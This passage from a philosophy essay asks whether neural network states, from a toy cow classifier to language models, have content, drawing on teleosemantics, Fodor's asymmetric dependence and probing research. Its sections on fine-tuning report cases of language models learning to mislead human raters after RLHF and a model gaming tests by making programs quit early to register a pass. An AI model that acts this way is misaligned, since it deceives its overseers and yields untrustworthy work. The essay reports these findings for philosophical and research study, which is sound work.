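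The connections even compete, since a classifier that has already learned to rely on G gives C very little weight. Without weight decay, however, useless weights may stay where they started, so the case for differential retention is weaker. A setting that builders choose for practical reasons would then affect whether internal states have functions.

Shea's account avoids this problem because learning can stabilise an outcome even when there are no rivals. S is high for cows on grass because training repeatedly reduced the gap between S and the target. It is also high for many different pictures, so the outcome meets his first requirement. Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, equates what a network has been trained to do with the task it was designed to perform. He takes the representations to be patterns of activation across a whole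 layer rather than single units such as G.

For the cow classifier, though, training and design don't specify the same task. Training stabilised a match between S and the target on 1,000 images, which "cow" and "grass" fit equally well, so it gives S a function without settling its content. The builders' design settles the content as "cow", but only by relying on their thoughts about cows.

Millikan has another way to give functions to things that have no earlier versions. A chameleon on an unusual branch may turn a shade of brown that no chameleon has turned before. The colour still has the function of matching the branch, because the system that produced it has the function of matching the animal to whatever is behind it. By analogy, a training program has the function of lowering the loss, and the weights it produces inherit the function of lowering the loss on the training images. This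 argument would work even if gradient descent were nothing like selection. But the training program's function comes from its programmers, not from natural selection as the camouflage system's does.

### Functions from designers

Dretske was sceptical about functions that come from designers. In his 1985 address "Machines and the Mental", he argued that a pocket calculator doesn't really add. Its symbols stand for numbers to the people who use it, but this meaning doesn't affect what the machine does. Papineau similarly distinguishes original representation, which needs natural selection as a "blind" designer, from codes and computer languages, which get their meaning from conscious designers.

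A trained network falls between the two, because people choose its loss and its data but not its weights. Cappelen and Dever suggest that an AI system's function might come from its designers' intentions, from whatever counts as survival for the system, or from the goals of the people and the machine taken together, but they don't decide among these.

Daniel Dennett used a drinks machine to argue that such questions may have no deeper answer. The machine is built in the United States, and one of its internal states occurs when someone inserts a quarter. If someone inserts a worthless metal disc of the right size and weight, the state occurs in error. The owner then ships the machine to Panama, where a local coin, the quarter-balboa, causes the same state. At first we might call this a mistake too. Once the machine is in regular use there, the response to the quarter-balboa is correct and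 a United States quarter causes the error, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thought there was no further fact about what the state really meant. He thought the same was true of frogs and people, with natural selection in the owner's role.

Suppose the builders sell a copy of the cow classifier to a company that maps pasture. The version that learned to print "cow" for any picture with grass suits this new job better than the old one. If the users' purpose fixes the function, a high S for an empty meadow was an error before the sale and is correct afterwards. If training fixes the function, the sale changes nothing, but "cow" and "grass" remain equally good interpretations of S.

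Selection history can also support the new function. Some philosophers hold that only recent selection determines a trait's function, which explains why a penguin's flippers no longer have the function of flight. If the company keeps installing copies of the program because they find pasture, those copies have recently been selected for finding pasture rather than cows. The company is selecting among programs, so this can happen while the weights stay frozen.

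Training and design can also contribute different parts of a function. Cappelen and Dever imagine a programmer who trains a network to predict which borrowers will default on bank loans. The programmer then changes the score to measure how much money each wrong verdict costs. The network now makes more mistakes about defaults but fewer expensive ones. Cappelen and Dever suggest that its "yes" may have changed from "safe from default" to "safe from costly default", in which case its error rate hasn't really risen.

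Finally, the programmer scores the network only by the overall state of the bank's finances. Profits rise, but nobody can say which property of an application makes the network output "yes". Cappelen and Dever object to the answer that "yes" means "this loan will improve the bank's finances". If a human adviser told us only that he looked for such loans, they argue, we would think he was hiding his method. He must look for some other property, and he looks for it because it is good for the bank.

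The two candidates differ in the same way as the frog's small, dark, moving thing and its food. The programmer set the measure of success by connecting the score to the bank's accounts, but the network came to respond to a particular property through training, and nobody had that property in mind. Training can therefore give a network a sensitivity that its designers never specified.

A builder's intentions could help fix the content of a network's states by shaping the network's history, without that content depending on how anyone now reads the states. Breeders of pointers chose which dogs to mate by how well the dogs showed hunters where the birds were. Those choices gave the dogs' pose its function, and the pose would keep that function even if every hunter forgot what it was for. But this explanation relies on people who already had thoughts about birds or cows, so it is circular in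 the same way as the appeal to what a teacher would have corrected.

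## What language models are trained to track

The cow classifier succeeded in training whenever its output matched a label a person had typed. A large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, is trained in several stages, and success means something different in each. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text. In fine-tuning, its builders adjust it using example answers, people's ratings of its answers, or the results of automatic checks.

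Suppose that after training, a pattern of activation is high whenever the model processes a story about a cow in a field. The pattern might represent a fact about the text, such as that the word "milk" is likely to appear soon. It might represent an opinion, such as that the writer thinks there is a cow. Or it might represent the cow itself. If content depends on what training rewarded, we need cases in which the likely text, the writer's opinion and the facts about the world differ to tell which of these the pattern represents.

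| Stage | What counts as success | A case that separates the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | A high probability for the next token in the text | A mistake that many writers repeat |
| Fine-tuning on preferences | An answer that raters prefer | A false answer that convinces the raters |
| Fine-tuning on automatic checks | Passing a program's tests or a proof checker | A wrong program that passes the tests |

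### Predicting the next token

A token is a word or part of a word. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. Suppose the words "The capital of Australia is" often appear in the training texts, followed by "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" 30% of the time. A model that can't tell from the preceding text which name comes next gets its lowest average loss, 0.61, by giving the two names probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A model that gave "Canberra" 0.99 and "Sydney" 0.01 would be closer to the truth about Australia, but its average loss would be 1.39.

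This favours the view that the internal states of pre-trained models represent only patterns in text. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, defends that view on teleosemantic grounds and concludes that these states represent co-occurrence statistics, or which words tend to appear together.

But a model can get a loss below 0.61 if it can tell the passages apart. Atlases print "Canberra", while a confused character in a novel may say "Sydney". A state that tracked what kind of writer produced the passage, and what such a writer would know, would lower the loss. So predicting text well may depend on states that track something besides text.

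Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on this possibility to argue that a model's states can be about the world. *The Vector Grounding Problem*, published in 2026, asks whether those states can meet the two conditions mentioned earlier: an informational link to things in the world and a history of selection that gives the states the function of carrying that information.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* argues that language models easily meet the first condition. Writers see cows and write about them, and the model learns from what they write. The model's connection to cows is indirect, but so are many of our own connections to things. The paper points out that most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because other people passed the information on.

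For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from its ultimate functions, which are whatever it achieves by predicting tokens. They argue that pre-training can select for states that track the world because there are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. For example, a farm with ten fields, each with or without a cow, has 1,024 possible arrangements. If a passage can mention the fields in any order, there are about 3.7 billion possible passages, even when every writer uses the same wording. A model that memorised the passages would need enormous storage, whereas a model that kept track of ten yes-or-no facts could predict how any of them continues.

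This explains why a model might develop ten states that correspond to the fields, but it doesn't yet show that the states are about the fields. If a writer invents a cow in the third field and mentions it again later, the model predicts the later sentence best by tracking the invented cow. The state helps because it matches the passage, and it would help just as much if there were no farm. Real farms matter because they keep honest passages consistent, but a careful novelist can make a passage about an invented farm consistent too. This is the distality problem again, because the passage stands between the state and the field.

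In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière put the argument from pre-training "more tentatively" than their main argument, which concerns fine-tuning. They consider the pre-training argument most plausible for domains with strict rules, such as board games.

### A board that no one built

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move turns over any opposing discs it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves without telling it the rules or showing it a board. One version learned from 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only about 0.01% of the time.

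The researchers then fitted probes to the activations to find out whether each square was empty, black or white. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified 1.7% of the squares, whereas similar probes on an untrained network misclassified more than a quarter. Next, the researchers altered the activations until the probes indicated a different position, and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves in that position. The alteration reduced the average number of mistakes by this measure from 2.68 to 0.12. The model was therefore using the board information in its activations to predict moves.

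Linear probes did much worse in this first study, with error rates of at least 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why. The original probes were trained to classify discs as black or white, but the model tracks which discs belong to the player about to move, so a black disc switches between "mine" and "yours" every turn. When the researchers labelled the discs that way, linear probes were right about 99% of the time. By changing the activations along a single direction, they could turn a disc from "yours" to "mine", and the model's predicted moves changed accordingly.

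Later work made it less clear that the model tracks the whole board. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, took models that had learned Othello from lists of moves and fine-tuned them to produce the board. The boards often contained errors, but even those with errors tended to allow the same next moves as the true board. We should expect this if pre-training rewards a model for tracking only as much of the board as it needs to predict a legal move. Two positions that allow the same moves now may allow different ones later, so pre-training still rewards a model for distinguishing them, but more weakly.

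Othello-GPT gives good evidence that training shaped some of its states to carry information about the board position. However, it can't show whether those states track the board or the text, because in Othello the list of moves completely determines the position. If a clerk at a tournament writes down the wrong square, the model's state will fit the written list and not the discs on the table. That will improve its next prediction if the clerk goes on to record the game his list describes. The 20 million random games involved no physical boards, so the states can't be about those, though they may represent positions in an abstract game, which is more than word frequencies.

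Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that games are a special case because, unlike ordinary text, they have fixed pieces and exact rules. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that a structural match, such as the one between the states and the board, isn't enough by itself to settle what the states represent. It still treats content about the world as a real possibility for models trained on text.

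Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model can acquire new functions while it processes a prompt. If a prompt pairs colour words with the amounts of red, green and blue in each colour, a model may work out the rule and apply it to a new word, although its weights stay the same. They think that this process selects activation patterns that suit the task, which concerns colours rather than words. But the patterns last for only one prompt, and it's hard to identify anything within it that persists because it succeeded earlier. The ability to learn from prompts does persist for that reason, since it succeeded during pre-training.

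### Answers that people prefer

A model fresh from pre-training continues texts, and it may continue a question with more questions. Builders usually begin by training it on examples of good answers. They then collect preferences: raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the builders use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. Its usual loss is

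−log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

where σ is the sigmoid function from the cow classifier. If the preferred answer scores 1.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the loss is 0.47, and it falls as the gap widens. The builders then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly without departing too far from its earlier behaviour. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, does without the reward model and directly raises the probability of the preferred answers.

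Coelho Mollo and Millière base their main argument on this stage. They imagine judges who rank answers only by how much truth and how little falsehood they contain. Training on these rankings strengthens the internal states that help the model give accurate answers, and those states help because they carry information about the world. Since success now depends on whether the answer fits the facts, the states acquire the function of tracking the facts. They keep that function even when they fail to perform it, so a model that often invents things can still have states about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that helpfulness and harmlessness, two other standards raters commonly apply, also depend on the world, since whether advice helps or harms someone depends on what happens when they follow it.

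Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects to the large role this argument gives to fine-tuning. He finds it odd that a fairly marginal procedure should determine whether a model's states are about something, when pre-training is what makes the models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness doesn't matter, since many simple animals have states that are about something. The reply seems right, because a small amount of training can change what success depends on. But their account also has an odd consequence. They imagine a model that goes through pre-training alone and, by an extraordinary coincidence, ends up with exactly the same weights as a fine-tuned model. On their account, if a state of the fine-tuned model is about the world because of fine-tuning, the same state in the pre-trained model is not about the world.

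A more damaging objection is that fine-tuning redirects a model's states towards human beliefs, as people express them in texts and ratings, and not towards the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* reaches this conclusion, and Cojocariu (2026) reaches a similar one in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* by comparing the model with a frog. A frog that misses a fly goes hungry itself, whereas a language model is adjusted in training to suit raters, and they are the ones in touch with the world. Cojocariu therefore says that the model borrows its connection to the world. A rater gives the model only a number, which makes similar text more or less likely.

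Cojocariu also imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. Their use of words soon changes, because "outside" now means a lethal vacuum. The model keeps recommending a step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on the settlers' writing. He argues that the model's states vary with text about a world, not with the world itself.

The example is less decisive than it looks. A person who slept through the journey and woke up believing she was on Earth might give the same advice, and we would say that her belief about what was outside was out of date and therefore false, not that she had no such belief. The case of uranium also shows that borrowing doesn't rule out content. The example does show that a model with frozen weights and no new information can't correct itself, whereas the sleeper would do so as soon as she looked through a window.

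So where the raters' contribution comes from matters less than what it tracks. A number can transfer a standard from one system to another, but we still need to know whether that standard is truth or the raters' approval.

### "True" or "judged true"?

Suppose developers train a model to classify statements as true or false, using labels from human raters. Suppose also that training produces an internal state, T, that rises when the model is about to answer "true". T could mean that the statement is true or that people judge it true. If the raters are always right, both meanings fit the training data equally well.

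Raters' mistakes can distinguish a state that tracks truth from one that tracks what raters generally think, but only if some feature of the statements predicts the mistakes. Suppose raters mislabel 100 of 1,000 statements through random slips. No feature of a statement predicts the slips, so the model does best by giving the right label a probability of 0.9, with an average loss of about 0.33. A state that tracks truth does as well as one that tracks what raters generally think.

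Now suppose that the raters mislabel 100 of the 1,000 statements because they share the same misconceptions, such as that people use only 10% of their brains. A state that tracks truth matches only 900 labels, and if the output depends on that state alone, the loss can't fall below 0.33. A state that tracks what people judge true can match all 1,000 and bring the loss close to zero. Pre-training makes such a state easy to build, since the model has already processed many texts that repeat the misconceptions. But if the raters share only one mistake in 1,000, the difference in loss shrinks to about 0.008, and the model may come to rely on whichever state is easier to use.

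Teleosemantics lets the vervets' call mean "eagle" even if most of the calls are false, because only the true calls benefited the vervets. The same reasoning doesn't show that T means "true", because the model's loss fell just as much when it matched a mistaken label as when it matched a correct one. The common feature of all its successes is that people judged the statement true. On Millikan's approach, then, T means "judged true" if the raters' mistakes are systematic, and the ICML paper's conclusion looks correct for this case.

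Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that the builders asked for truth, and that the raters would withdraw a label if they discovered their mistake. But then the content of T depends on what people intended, which is the circle Fodor warned about. They could also say that human judgment itself has the function of being true, so a state with the function of matching it has truth as a more remote aim. T's content would then depend on how far along this chain of functions we look. *The Vector Grounding Problem* dismisses general worries about exactly what a state represents as misguided once we treat a theory of content as a scientific explanation. But here the two candidates lead to different predictions, because we could use a state that tracks truth, but not one that tracks judgment, to learn that a popular belief is false.

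There is some evidence that training on ratings follows the raters' judgment when it differs from the truth. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues asked people with limited time to evaluate a model's answers before and after RLHF. The model got no better at the tasks, but people became more likely to accept its wrong answers, by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18 on programming problems. These results concern the model's behaviour, and a model whose internal states tracked the truth perfectly could behave the same way, so we have to examine those states to find out whether they do.

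### Searching for truth in the activations

Christiano, Cotra and Xu named this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagine a network that predicts what a security camera will show in a vault containing a diamond. The builders train an additional part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using answers from people who watch the video. One possible reporter translates whatever the network tracks about the diamond into an answer. Another predicts what a person watching the video would say. If a thief removes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the first answers "no" and the second answers "yes". The two reporters agree in every case that people can label correctly, so the training doesn't favour the first.

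Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid human labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They turned each question into a pair of statements, one answering "yes" and the other "no", and looked for a direction in the activations that gave the two statements probabilities p and q with a low value of

(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)²

The first term is small when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is near 0. Probabilities that track truth make both terms small, since exactly one statement in each pair is true, but so do probabilities that track popular opinion. For example, people who believe that we use only 10% of our brains also believe that the opposite is false. Matching their opinion with p = 1 and q = 0 gives a score of zero, even though the first statement is false.

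Levinstein and Herrmann tested this method in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), along with a supervised probe by Azaria and Mitchell. Both methods failed to generalise in basic ways. The supervised probe did badly on sentences containing "not" when it had been trained only on sentences without the word, so it had not found a representation of truth. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) showed that the method of Burns and colleagues tends to find whatever feature is most prominent. When they inserted the opinion of a character called Alice into the text, the method often found Alice's opinion.

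More recent results answer much of Levinstein and Herrmann's empirical complaint. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), Bao and colleagues found that not all models have a consistent direction for truth, but that more capable ones tend to, especially where negation is involved. Probes trained on simple statements also worked on more complex sentences and on answers to questions. These results don't show whether the direction tracks truth or what informed people accept, because on ordinary facts the researchers' labels fit both.

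*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2023) comes closest to testing systematic error. The researchers fine-tuned models to make systematic mistakes when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. Linear probes fitted on the contexts with correct answers could usually recover the correct answer in Bob's contexts too, even though the model gave the wrong one. The best method closed 89% of the performance gap between the two kinds of context. A network can evidently represent both the correct answer and the answer it was trained to give. But half of these models' training examples rewarded correct answers, and raters who share a misconception never provide such examples for the questions it affects.

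Training can therefore leave T tracking judgment while some other state, perhaps from pre-training, tracks the facts more closely. Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility in their post that the contents of a model's states are partly or wholly "alien". A state might track some mixture of truth, popularity and confident phrasing that was useful for prediction and reward but that we have no word for.

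### Checks without raters

Developers don't need a rater when a computer can check the answer. DeepSeek rewarded its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, for mathematical answers that matched a known result and for programs that passed tests. It avoided neural reward models for these tasks, partly because a model can learn to exploit them.

A test that runs a program doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of that program, so the charge of borrowing from raters is weaker here. But a program can still pass the tests without doing the task. For example, if the task is to write a function that returns the largest number in a list, and the test lists are 3, 1, 2 and 5, 4, a function that returns the first number passes both tests. If training rewards a state for going high whenever such a program appears, the state might mean "returns the largest number", "returns the first number"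 or "passes the tests". Real models sometimes find cruder solutions. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a model in training that learned to make its program quit early in a way that the testing software counted as a pass. Training gave this full reward, although quitting early did nothing to solve the task.

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules, so, apart from bugs, it accepts a proof exactly when it is valid in the system. The remaining gap is between the formal statement and what a mathematician means by it. Lean's main library defines division by zero to give zero, so Lean accepts a proof that 1/0 = 0. A state that tracks provability in Lean correctly marks that formula as provable, although a mathematician who read it in the ordinary way would object.

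Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the same reasoning to systems that use images or robots. CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, processes images, but its training rewards only correct matching. SayCan uses a language model to break instructions into steps for a robot, but the robot's successes and failures never change the language model. On their account, neither the images nor the robot's body gives these systems states about the world. They look more favorably on newer models that learn to control a robot by training on images, instructions and movements together, because some of these models' states persist by helping the robot bring about a certain result. Putting a cup on a shelf is a plainer kind of success than getting a rater's approval, though someone still has to decide that the cup belongs there.

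### Output words and internal states

What T means is a separate question from what the word "true" means on the user's screen. English speakers gave that word its meaning before anyone trained a language model. Grindrod thinks we should judge a model's words by theories of linguistic meaning instead of theories of mental content. He argues that a model's outputs can be meaningful because of their place in an existing language, even if the model's internal states don't meet the conditions for thought.

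*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* takes the opposite view. An expression can usually mean several things, and the paper argues that only a speaker's intentions settle which. If language models have no such intentions, their words mean nothing, however easily we read meaning into them. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold instead that outputs are about the world when internal states about the world help produce them.

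If Grindrod is right, a word and the internal state behind it can differ in truth as well as in meaning. Suppose the model from the labelling example receives the statement that people use only 10% of their brains. T goes high, and the model prints "true". The printed answer is false, because "true" keeps its ordinary English meaning. But if training has given T the content "people judge this true", then T is accurate, because many people do believe the statement.

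## Accounts of meaning that do not rely on training history

On a teleosemantic account, whether T is accurate depends on what raters rewarded before anyone used the model. Some philosophers think a state's meaning should depend instead on how the system works now. Fodor proposed such a theory in 1987 and revised it in 1990. He starts from the idea that errors depend on successes but not the reverse. A distant fox can make someone think "dog", but only because it looks like a dog and dogs make her think "dog". If dogs stopped having that effect on her, foxes would stop too. But she could learn to tell foxes from dogs and still recognise dogs.

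### Asymmetric dependence

Philosophers call this relation asymmetric dependence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the theory, a state means X if it meets these conditions:

1. It is a law that Xs cause the state.
2. If anything else causes the state, it does so only because Xs do, and Xs don't cause the state only because the other thing does.
3. This dependence holds at a single time, so that breaking the link from Xs would immediately break the other links.

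The third condition excludes history. After Pavlov's training, a bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivating isn't a thought about food. Fodor therefore can't use the order in which causal links formed to determine what a state means.

That order would have been useful for the cow classifier. Training gave weight to G, the grass detector, only because the labeller responded to cows and the cows stood on grass. It would have given weight to C, the cow-outline detector, even if the pictures had contained no grass. Historically, the link from grass to S depends on a link from cows, and not the reverse. On a historical version of the theory, S might therefore mean "cow", though only by way of the labeller's thoughts about cows. Fodor, however, has to find the asymmetry in the finished network.

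### Cutting the weights

We can look for it by cutting connections, which means setting their weights to 0. An example is the classifier in which both weights are 0.5 and S is the weighted sum.

| Change | S for cow on sand | S for empty meadow | S for cow on grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cut the weight from G | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cut the weight from C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cut both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

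S still rises for cows on sand if the weight from G is removed, and for empty meadows if the weight from C is removed. The two links work independently, so S above zero means neither "cow" nor "grass".

"Cow or grass" meets the conditions, as long as nothing else raises S. Cummins describes this as the result Fodor wants for concepts that really are disjunctive, where two links are on a par. But with this content, the high value for an empty meadow is correct. S also had this content after one step of training in Fodor's own argument against the learning period, where it counted as an objection to Dretske. If the conditions are applied to S reaching 1 instead of rising above zero, "cow and grass" meets them, again with no errors on any of these pictures.

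The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar difficulty for thoughts about animals. A dog can affect someone's thoughts through how it looks or how it sounds. If we break the link between a certain doggish look and her thought, the sound can still cause the thought, and vice versa. There may then be no fundamental link on which all the others depend, in which case the thought would have no meaning.

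A defender of Fodor could object that cutting weights is the wrong test, because Fodor's theory is about laws that relate properties, such as being a cow and being in a certain state. In a 1990 passage quoted in Rønning's *Naturalizing Meaning* (2008), Fodor says that truths about such laws are deeper than truths about what would happen to particular things, and that someone can know a law without knowing much about which of these "what if" claims it makes true. On this view, a classifier with a missing weight is a different machine, and we can't learn from its behaviour how the laws governing the original depend on one another.

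This reply protects the theory but creates two serious problems. Cows raise S because of the pixels, the detectors and the weights, so if changes to these are irrelevant, it is hard to see what evidence could show that one link depends on another. And if the connection between cows and S in one small program is too local to count as a law, S fails the theory's first condition and has no content.

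The test would also be unfair if a different cut gave a different answer, but for grass and cows it doesn't. Without changing the weights, we could shave the cows into odd shapes so that they no longer activate C, or spray the grass brown so that it no longer activates G. Either change breaks one route and leaves the other working, while disabling the output unit breaks both, so none of these changes reveals an asymmetry.

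### Causes that share a route

When two causes activate a state by the same route, it does matter where we imagine breaking the link. Cummins shows this with mice and shrews, and the same is true of real and plywood cows, which both raise S by activating C. Cutting C's weight breaks both links, while changing how one kind of cow looks breaks only that kind's link. To get the asymmetry Fodor needs, we have to imagine breaking the real cows' link at C's weight but the plywood cows' link at their appearance. Cummins admits that he has no decisive argument against breaking the two links in different ways, but he finds it hard to believe that a state means "mouse" because of such a carefully chosen pair of conditions.

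Mark Greenberg generalises the point in *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight*, arguing that the link supposed to fix the content usually relies on some mechanism that the other links don't use, so we can remove that mechanism and leave the other links intact. Suppose the builders add a reader that activates C whenever it finds the word "cow" in a caption. If we then disconnect the camera, captions still raise S but cows no longer do. This is a problem for Fodor even though the case seems to favour him, since the word appears to raise S only through the route that cows use.

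A plywood cow and the word "cow" in a caption can both cause a thought of a cow, but only the plywood cow causes a mistaken one. Manfredi and Summerfield (1992), in *Robustness without asymmetry*, point out that the "disjunction problem" is several problems, and that explaining error wouldn't by itself explain why a thought keeps its meaning whatever causes it. They warn against assuming that one solution will solve all of these problems, and they argue that Fodor's conditions fail in any case.

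Another objection is that a microelectrode could trigger a brain state whether or not dogs do, which violates the second condition. Researchers routinely intervene on networks this way, for example by setting S to 1. Read strictly, the theory then implies that S has no content, not even "cow or grass". Jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once couldn't distinguish and called jade, raise a different problem. Breaking either mineral's link to the thought of jade would break the other's, so the dependence is symmetric and, by the theory's standard, the thought means neither.

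The theory also has its own version of the distality problem. Breaking the link between cow outlines and S would stop cows on sand from raising S, but outlines would still raise S if cows looked different. This asymmetry favours outlines over cows as the meaning of S. Fodor gave two reasons for denying that his theory implies that thoughts are about nearby stimuli, but Adams and Aizawa (1997) dispute his reasoning in *Fodor’s Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*.

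The most serious objection is that the dependence may be explained by meaning, and so can't be what gives a state its meaning. A brain state is a set of chemical events, which many things could cause directly. If foxes cause it only because dogs do, the natural explanation is that the person takes foxes for dogs, and that already gives her state the content "dog". Cummins makes a related point with a girl called Broomhilda, whose tribe needs a mouse for a potion. Mice are so rare that she learns to catch them by practising on shrews, which she can't tell apart from mice. Cummins says her state means "mouse" because the purpose of the lessons was to catch a mouse, although the state's link to mice is no more basic than its link to shrews. Fodor replies that only her present dispositions count, but then he can't appeal to the purpose of the lessons, which was what seemed to make it a mistake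 to apply the state to shrews.

### Structural correspondence

Ramsey's comparison of representations with maps belongs to another family of theories, which rely on structural correspondence, a match between relations among internal states and relations among things outside. The standard example is the place cells in a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a certain place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to excite each other, so the pattern of connections between cells matches the pattern of distances between places. According to several models of route-planning, the rat's brain can run this network while the rat stands still and use the connections to find the shortest way to a goal.

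Such matches are too easy to find. S has the values 0, 0.5 and 1 on the four kinds of picture. If we pair these values with Mercury, Venus and Earth, a higher value of S always goes with a planet farther from the Sun, even though S has nothing to do with planets. A match with a complicated structure is harder to get by accident. But a large network has so many states, and so many relations among them, that a researcher who looks long enough can expect to find one.

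In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams examines what else a structural match needs to ground content. He discusses Abdou and colleagues' (2021) finding that the arrangement of language models' activations for colour words partly matches the arrangement of the colours, so that words for similar colours tend to produce similar activations. This match might be a coincidence, or it might arise because the activations match how people use colour words, and that use matches the colours. In the second case, the model would rely on the match with text, and the match with colours would be a side effect.

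Williams therefore requires the system to exploit the correspondence. This means that its later processing must respond to the relations among the internal states, and its success must depend on how well those relations match the things outside.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that when a language model answers a question about Poland's capital, some layers add a vector (a list of numbers, one for each unit) to the activations, which moves the output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector for China tended to produce "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so the mechanism is more complicated than simple addition. Still, the results give Williams some reason to think that the difference between two activations, and not just each activation alone, affects what the model does next.

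It is harder to establish whether success depends on the match, because we first have to decide what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but few people hear the news and most still write "Warsaw". A model that answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. We cannot determine which task it has from its present activations.

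Williams bases his answer on training. He applies Shea's account, which he finds promising, and distinguishes the tasks of pre-trained and fine-tuned models much as Coelho Mollo and Millière do. Like them, he has to assume that the raters' approval matches the facts closely enough.

He also proposes adjusting a model's activations to match the pattern of words in text more closely, then the pattern of countries and their capitals, to see which change improves its performance more. These patterns differ because, for example, "Australia" may appear more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". Researchers should measure whether predictions become more probable for a model with only pre-training, and whether answers become more accurate for a fine-tuned model. The same intervention could give different results for the two models because their training histories set different standards for performance.

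Chen and colleagues (2023) came close to this experiment. They found directions in two models' activations that corresponded to latitude and longitude, and shifted the activations for cities along them. Shifting a city's activations away from its true coordinates made the models much worse at naming its country, while shifting them closer helped only slightly. Williams points out that both models had only been pre-trained, so the researchers should have scored them on giving probable answers instead of true ones. The researchers also did not test whether disrupting a match with patterns in text would have impaired the models as much.

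So Williams's version of the structural theory describes how a system is now but uses its past to determine what the system is for. The cow classifier shows why the theory needs something like this. The three values of S match how many of the two things, cow and grass, are present, but no training picture showed only one of them, so S never needed to be 0.5 in training. Whether 0.5 is a success for a meadow with no cow depends on the task. A theorist could avoid history by defining success as what is good for the system now, as some do for organisms, but nothing is good or bad for the classifier.

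### Swampman and copied weights

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp and, by chance, turning it into an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house and seems to recognise Davidson's friends. Swampman has no evolutionary past and has never learned anything, so if content depends on history, he has no thoughts about the house or anything else.

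Ruth Millikan accepts that an accidental double of a person would have no beliefs or intentions, because it would have the wrong history. She reached this conclusion in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*, three years before Davidson's paper. Papineau, as summarised in Abram Demski's post *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, replies that teleosemantics is a theory about the actual world, like the theory that water is H₂O. We can imagine another chemical that behaves just like water, but that doesn't show that water isn't H₂O.

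On Shea's account, the loss is temporary, because two of his stabilising processes, learning and survival, can work within a single life. Swampman would begin with no content but would start to acquire some as soon as his actions had consequences that shaped what he did next. Demski similarly suggests that Swampman's brain would quickly improve the fit between his thoughts and the world as he looked around.

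A network copied to a new computer has never been through training, but historical theories can easily distinguish it from Swampman. The copy's weight from G is 0.5 because training set the original's weight to 0.5. If training had produced 0.7, the copy would have 0.7 too. Millikan defines reproduction by this kind of dependence, and reproduction allows functions to pass from one item to the next. Swampman doesn't depend on Davidson in this way, because he would have been the same height even if Davidson had been taller.

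The real parallel to Swampman is a network whose weights were produced by chance, which is feasible if the network is small. Suppose a program stores the cow classifier's two weights and its bias as 8 bits each. There are then 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible settings, and an ordinary computer can generate that many at random very quickly. Papineau can set Swampman aside because nobody will ever meet him, but anyone could make a chance duplicate of the classifier. The duplicate has a history of selection if a builder generates settings until one has zero loss and keeps it for that reason, but not if the same setting comes up first and she installs it untested.

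Shea's reply doesn't work for the untested classifier, because its weights are frozen. Suppose the builder then runs a million more training steps on the original 1,000 pictures. The loss is already zero, so the gradient is zero and no weight changes. Anyone who thinks training gives S a function must decide whether these steps did so. They would have corrected the weights if the weights had drifted, but the weights never drifted. If it is enough that training would have corrected them, content no longer depends on what training actually changed. If that isn't enough, the million steps added nothing to S's content.

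### What each side has to accept

Demski separates two senses in which a thing can be optimised. It is historically optimised if an optimisation process, such as evolution or gradient descent, shaped it. It is structurally optimised if we can predict its features well by assuming that it serves a purpose, whatever its origin. Swampman is structurally but not historically optimised, so Demski treats the question of whether he has thoughts more as a choice between the two senses than as a dilemma.

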